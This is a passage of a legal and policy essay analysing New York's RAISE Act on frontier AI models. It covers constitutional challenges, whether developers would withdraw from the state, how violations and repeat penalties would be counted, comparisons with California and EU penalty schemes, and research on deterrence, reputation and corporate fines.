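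The Texas sale would have been the hardest application to defend. California's law governed only pork sold in California, and the Court stressed that state borders still matter. A New York order about a sale between a Californian company and a Texan customer would have come closer to regulating another state's trade directly. In its suit against Colorado's AI law, Elon Musk's company xAI similarly claims that the law covers transactions entirely outside the state, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. New York could have reduced the risk by enforcing the act only over deployments that affected its residents. If a court had found one application unconstitutional, the bill's last section would have kept the rest in force.

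*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, argues that the validity of a state's internet laws should depend partly on whether companies can tell which state a user is in. A company that runs its own chatbot usually can, so it could apply New York's rules only to New Yorkers. Developers that publish their models' weights can't tell where users are, so they have a stronger constitutional case against the act than companies such as OpenAI.

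The federal government may test some of these arguments. According to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026), President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or violate free speech. Levi and colleagues warned that the RAISE Act could be a target. Congress can override a state law, which an executive order cannot do by itself, but the Senate dropped the proposed pause on state AI laws on 1 July 2025, less than three weeks after New York's vote.

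### Would developers have withheld their models?

Opponents predicted that AI companies would leave New York or stop selling their best products there, according to National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025). The act would still have covered the models of a company that left the state but kept its New York customers. To avoid the act, a company had to withhold a model from New Yorkers and also develop and operate it outside the state.

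*New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Bores replied that there were "no economic reasons" for companies to withdraw from New York. The state has the third-largest economy in the country, and he considered the bill's burden relatively light. He allowed that a company might still withdraw out of "political pettiness", to make a point.

The estimated cost of the paperwork supports his argument. The American Enterprise Institute's highest estimate for the first year was 2,810 hours. At $200 an hour, that is $562,000, or less than a day and a half of the New York revenue in the earlier example. Many banks and media companies with offices across the country are also headquartered in New York, and they would be unlikely to choose a supplier whose model their head office could not use.

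The cost of the deployment ban is harder to estimate, because it depends on how likely a lawsuit is and how a judge would interpret "unreasonable". A company unsure whether its model's risk was unreasonable might have launched it elsewhere first and waited before launching it in New York. Bores's argument is weakest for free models, whose developers have no sales to lose.

Zeff's claim that withdrawal was largely what had happened in Europe is too strong, because the main American chatbots are available there, though some arrived months late. Meta is a better example. It announced in 2024 that it would withhold from the European Union new Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation. Its dispute with European regulators was largely about personal data, not safety plans. Still, Meta made this decision even though the European Union is a far larger market than New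 York.

California has offered a closer comparison since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the evidence is indirect. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The industry does not appear to be leaving the state. However, investment shows where companies raise money, not where they sell their products, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already based in San Francisco.

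OpenAI's conduct is more relevant. When it restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities in September, the limits it announced depended on the type of customer, not the customer's state. If SB 53 had been a serious deterrent, one might have expected OpenAI to treat Californians differently when releasing its riskiest model so far.

But SB 53 has no ban on deployment, so it is not evidence of how developers would have responded to the clause that worried them most. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, will test another disputed requirement, the independent audits that New York's legislators dropped. Companies will have to decide whether to keep offering their models in Illinois.

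## The penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million

Section 1422(1) of the June 2025 text let the attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation of section 1421 and up to $30 million for "any subsequent violation". Within those limits, the amount depended on the violation's severity.

Both figures were maximums, and the bill set no minimum, so a judge could, for example, have fined a developer $5,000 for a report that arrived an hour late. Davis Wright Tremaine wrongly describes the earlier version's fines as "starting at" $10 million.

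The same maximum penalties applied to every duty in section 1421. A developer that missed the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident risked up to $10 million for a first violation, as did one that knowingly released a model able to help kill thousands of people. Within that limit, the amount would have depended only on how severe the judge considered the violation.

The maximum penalties also didn't rise with the damage. If a court treated a forbidden release as a single first violation, the penalty could not exceed $10 million, which is 1% of $1 billion in damage and 0.02% of $50 billion.

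### What counted as one violation

The total a developer could owe depended on the number of violations, but the bill never defined a violation. Suppose a company launches a dangerous model with no safety protocol in effect, nothing published and no appropriate safeguards, and the launch itself breaks the deployment ban. The state would count four violations. The company would argue that it committed only one, because it launched one model and the penalty clause refers to section 1421 as a whole, not to its separate duties.

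If the $30 million ceiling applies to every violation after the first, the maximum penalty for *n* violations is $10 million plus $30 million times (*n* − 1). If it applies only after a court has found an earlier violation, the maximum penalty in a first lawsuit over *n* violations is $10 million times *n*.

| How a court might count | Violations | Maximum if each later one costs up to $30 million | Maximum if a court must already have found one |
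|---|---|---|---|
| One launch | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Each duty broken in that launch | 4 | $100 million | $40 million |
| Each duty, for two such launches | 8 | $220 million | $80 million |
| Each day of a 30-day delay in publishing a plan | 30 | $880 million | $300 million |

The daily count is the least likely, because the RAISE Act had no wording for it, while New York's legislators have included such wording in other laws. *N.Y. Gen. Bus. Law § 1103* (2024), on social media companies' terms of service, sets a penalty of up to $15,000 "per violation per day" and expressly applies it to late reports to the attorney general. That law took effect a week after the RAISE Act vote. Another state law, reproduced in FindLaw's *Violations and penalties* (2026), counts each item sold and each day as a separate violation.

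Some New York laws leave open how to count violations. The penalty for false advertising is up to $5,000 "for each violation", according to New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), so it is arguable whether a misleading advertisement seen by a million people is one violation or a million. Legislators can limit the total penalty with an overall cap. One statute on the New York State Senate website allows $100 for a first violation and $200 for each later one, up to a total of $1,000. The RAISE Act's June 2025 text had no overall cap.

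The Supreme Court faced the same question in *United States v. ITT Continental Baking* (1975). A company had bought competitors in breach of a Federal Trade Commission order, and it argued that each purchase was a single violation. The Court allowed daily penalties, partly because a company might otherwise treat one small fine as an acceptable cost of breaking the order. But the federal law in that case provided for daily penalties for continuing breaches.

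In *United States v. Reader's Digest Association* (1981), a federal appeals court treated each of nearly 18 million mailings as a separate violation. The maximum penalty was $10,000 per violation, or almost $180 billion in total, but the actual penalty was $1.75 million, about ten cents a letter. A New York court wouldn't have had to follow this case, but it shows that a high count of violations doesn't have to produce a high fine when the judge sets the amount.

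A New York judge would probably have counted each separate fault as one violation. A company with no plan cannot publish one, so the missing plan and the missing publication are the same fault, but a late report about a different model is a new one. On that approach, the dangerous launch might have counted as two or three violations.

### When a violation was "subsequent"

When one launch breaks several duties, all the breaches happen at the same time. A developer could therefore have argued that the $30 million ceiling required a later violation, and perhaps also a judgment on the earlier one.

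The Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase in *Deal v. United States* (1993), in which a man was convicted of six bank robberies at one trial. The law imposed a much longer sentence for a "second or subsequent" conviction, and the Court applied it to five of the six. In 2018 Congress changed the law to require that the earlier conviction be final before the new crime. New York's rule for repeat felons is also more lenient than the rule in *Deal*, because an earlier conviction counts only if the person was sentenced for it before committing the new crime.

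The bill used the word "violation", not "judgment", so its wording would have favored the state's argument. Still, requiring an earlier judgment makes sense if the higher ceiling is meant for companies that ignore a warning.

The bill also set no limit on how far apart two violations could be for the higher penalty to apply, so a late report in 2026 could have raised the maximum penalty for an unrelated late report in 2040. By contrast, the law that FindLaw reproduces raises its penalty only for a second violation within twelve months.

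The higher ceiling was also not tied to worse conduct. A company that had once filed a report a few hours late would have faced up to $30 million for doing it again, while a company with a clean record would have faced up to $10 million for releasing a model too dangerous to deploy. A judge could have set a low fine for the late report, but could not have fined the second company more than $10 million without finding more than one violation.

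A corporate group might have tried to reset the count by training each new model in a new subsidiary. Under the New York State Senate's copy of the first print, a court could hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and the structure would frustrate recovery. Print B had no such clause, so the state would have had to rely on the definition of a "person", which included a group acting in concert, or on the general law about sham companies.

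### From a percentage to a fixed sum

The first print capped penalties at 5% of the total compute cost of a developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15% for a later one. Print A replaced the percentages with dollar amounts, which print B kept. The two schemes give the same caps for a developer with a total compute cost of $200 million.

| Total compute cost | First print: first violation | First print: later violation | June 2025 text |
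|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $5 million | $15 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| $200 million | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| $450 million | $22.5 million | $67.5 million | $10 million and $30 million |
| $1 billion | $50 million | $150 million | $10 million and $30 million |

The change favoured the biggest developers. It doubled the maximum penalties for a developer that had only just become large enough for the act to cover it, and cut them by four-fifths for one that had spent $1 billion on compute. Few developers would have stayed below $200 million for long, because the total covered all of a developer's frontier models and a second full-size model would have taken it over that amount. Grok 3 alone probably cost around $450 million. The gap between the schemes was larger than the table shows, since the first print did not limit compute cost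 to the final training run.

A fixed sum had the clear advantage of not depending on the developer's own figures. The first print's percentages applied to the compute cost "as reported by the large developer", which had to send the attorney general an updated total every year with its audit report. A developer that ignored the act would have reported nothing, and its lawyers could have argued that a penalty of 5% of its reported cost was therefore zero. A developer that did report would have had a reason to choose a low estimate.

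The disadvantage of fixed penalties is that they lose value over time. The bill did not adjust them for inflation, so if prices rose 3% a year, the $10 million ceiling would have been worth about $7.4 million after ten years. Spending on training runs was also growing far faster than prices.

On 11 June, eight days after the date of print A, City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) still warned of the first print's penalties of 5% and 15%, or "fines of $5 million to $15 million". Those amounts were half the maximums then in the bill, and even under the first print they were correct only for a developer that had spent exactly $100 million.

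### How other laws set their fines

SB 1047, the Californian bill vetoed in 2024, also set its fines as percentages of the cost of the computing used to train the model, at 10% for a first violation and 30% for a later one. For the cheapest model it covered, which cost just over $100 million, these came to about $10 million and $30 million. New York's final figures match these amounts, though this may be a coincidence. SB 1047's fines applied only after harm or an imminent threat.

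SB 53, which California enacted instead, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, also depending on severity. As Gluck explains, it has no higher rate for repeat violations.

Under the European Union's AI Act, by contrast, the maximum fine can rise with a company's revenue. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with little or no revenue can still be fined up to €15 million.

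The example in the next table is a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion that has trained one frontier model at a compute cost of $1 billion.

| Law or bill | Most it could pay for a first violation | Most it could pay for a later one |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | $300 million |
| RAISE Act, first print | $50 million | $150 million |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 text | $10 million | $30 million |
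| RAISE Act, 2026 rewrite | $1 million | $3 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million | $600 million |

Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million penalty, which would have matched California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The $3 million ceiling for later violations is what remains of the legislature's scheme.

The rewrite also penalises fewer violations. New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) limits the attorney general's penalties to large frontier developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a forbidden false statement, fail to report an incident or break their own framework. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including incident reports, but this section sets no penalty for those developers. It also doesn't mention court orders, although Gluck's comparison lists them.

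The rewrite does set a daily penalty for one failure. Morrison Foerster reports that a large developer operating without a current disclosure statement can owe $1,000 a day. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in more than $500 million.

### Minor breaches and time to correct them

Jack Clark complained that minor breaches could bring large fines and that a developer might get no time to correct a deficient plan. The bill's text supports both complaints. A late report could bring a penalty of up to $10 million, and the attorney general did not have to warn a developer before suing.

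New York's social media law has two protections that the RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, lacked. A company has 30 days from notice of a violation to correct it, and pays no penalty if it does. The court must also consider whether the company made "a reasonable, good faith attempt to comply". Under the June 2025 text of the RAISE Act, the court was to consider only the severity of the violation. A judge might have treated an honest mistake as less severe, but the bill did not provide for that.

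Bores answered that a right to correct violations, combined with enforcement by the attorney general alone, is "effectively toothless" and could lead to uneven enforcement. He meant that a company could ignore the law until the state noticed, fix the problem within the deadline and pay nothing. A model could, for example, be on sale for a year without a safety plan.

A correction period suits some of the duties much better than others. A developer can rewrite a vague section of its plan in 30 days, but it can't undo the publication of dangerous weights, because other people already have copies. Giving a company time to correct a lie also makes little sense. Legislators could have let a developer correct, once, a plan it had published in good faith and left the other duties alone. That would have met most of Clark's objection with little loss of safety.

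The June 2025 text punished only "knowingly" false or misleading statements, so an honest early guess in an incident report was not a violation if it turned out to be wrong. The rewritten act also lets developers file an amended report. Hasty reporting is therefore a smaller problem than Eden (2026) suggests in *New York's RAISE Act*. He argues that developers must either report within 72 hours on incomplete information, and risk being accused of inaccuracy, or wait and miss the deadline. He finds no protection for preliminary reports made in good faith.

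Constitutional limits on excessive fines would have made it very hard to defend an extreme penalty, such as $10 million for a harmless one-hour delay in filing a report. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to confiscate $357,144 that a man had failed to declare when taking it out of the country. The money was lawful, and the Supreme Court found the forfeiture "grossly disproportional" to what was essentially a failure to report. The Court has not settled whether the same protection covers companies, though New York's constitution also bans excessive fines.

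### Were the sums too small to matter?

The AI Alliance called the penalties "steep" on its campaign page against the bill. Eden thinks even the lower amounts in the rewrite are harsh for small companies, but calls $1 million "a rounding error" for the largest. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, $30 million is 0.15% of revenue, or about 13 hours of sales. Anthropic was spending more than that every seven hours in the third quarter of 2026.

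The penalties would have been a greater burden for a developer with little revenue. Transformer noted that the June 2025 text could cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, started by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, which is thought to be training large models without selling anything. For a company that had spent $110 million on computing, a $30 million fine would be more than a quarter of that amount. Eden's example of a startup with $50 million in funding is a poor one, because such a company could not have met the $100 million spending test.

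*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, set out the standard theory of deterrence. A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Under this theory, a company's incentive to comply with the RAISE Act varies greatly from one duty to another.

The highest estimate of the first-year cost of complying with the paperwork was about $562,000. With a $10 million fine, a company would save money by complying if it thought its chance of paying the full amount was above 5.6%. With a $1 million fine, the chance would have to be above 56%. A missing safety plan is easy to notice, so a $10 million fine should have been enough to make complying worthwhile.

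Obeying the deployment ban, however, could cost a company more than the fine. A laboratory that would lose $300 million by delaying a model for two months would lose $10 million in two days and $30 million in six. If the launch were treated as four violations, the maximum fine would be $100 million, equal to 20 days of delay. On these figures, the fine alone, even if the company were certain to pay it, would not have stopped a company that was determined to release, but a court order to take the model off the market could have.

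Some research suggests that a small fine can encourage the behaviour it is meant to deter. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. Late collection roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt that they were paying for a service. AI laboratories are very different from parents, but a company's lawyers might well treat a penalty of up to $10 million as an expense to budget for.

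*What Works?* (2016), a review of corporate crime studies by Natalie Schell-Busey, Sally Simpson and colleagues, found that single measures, such as punishment alone, had inconsistent effects, while combinations did deter crime. That supports a law with inspections, publicity and several kinds of sanction more than it supports any particular fine. None of the research discussed here studied AI developers or compared capped fines with uncapped ones.

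### Reputation and ordinary lawsuits

In *RTFB the RAISE Act*, Zvi Mowshowitz presumed that after a real disaster the fines would be "the least of your problems". Damages from lawsuits would have been much larger than the fines. If 100 victims or their families each won $5 million, the developer would owe $500 million, 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation. But victims would first have to prove that the developer was at fault and that its model had contributed to their injuries. The developer might also lack the money to pay. Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company has too little reason to be careful when the harm it could cause is greater than everything it owns. The same problem weakens the case for fines that grow with the damage, since a company that would go bankrupt at $2 billion has no more to fear from a fine of $100 billion.

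Damage to a company's reputation can cost far more than a fine. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), by Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, estimated that American companies accused of misstating their accounts lost over seven times as much in market value through damaged reputation as they paid in legal penalties.

That finding does not hold for every kind of wrongdoing. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), John Armour, Colin Mayer and Andrea Polo found that British financial firms suffered large reputational losses when they had harmed their customers or investors, but not when they had harmed other people. Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly had similarly found that when American companies broke environmental rules, their market value fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties.

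This is probably because customers leave a company that has cheated them, but not always one whose pollution has harmed other people. Most victims of a biological attack would not be customers of the company whose chatbot helped the attacker. A developer that lied about its safety tests would lose more customers, because businesses rely on those tests when they choose a supplier. Damage to a developer's reputation might therefore have helped enforce the ban on false statements more than the ban on dangerous deployments. However, a disaster that killed hundreds of people would attract far more attention than an ordinary pollution case, so the comparison may understate the damage to an AI company.

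Publicity can also make a modest fine more effective. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson studied the US workplace safety agency's policy of issuing press releases about employers fined more than a set amount. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. New York's attorney general also announces important cases in press releases. Because there are only a handful of large developers, all of them would have heard about the first case.

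The threat of lawsuits and reputational damage deters a company least when it has taken a serious risk but nobody has been hurt, because no victim can sue and the public may never find out. The best argument for the RAISE Act's penalties is that they could apply in those cases. The maximum penalties were high enough to make a company write a plan and file its reports, but too low to make it give up two months of sales.
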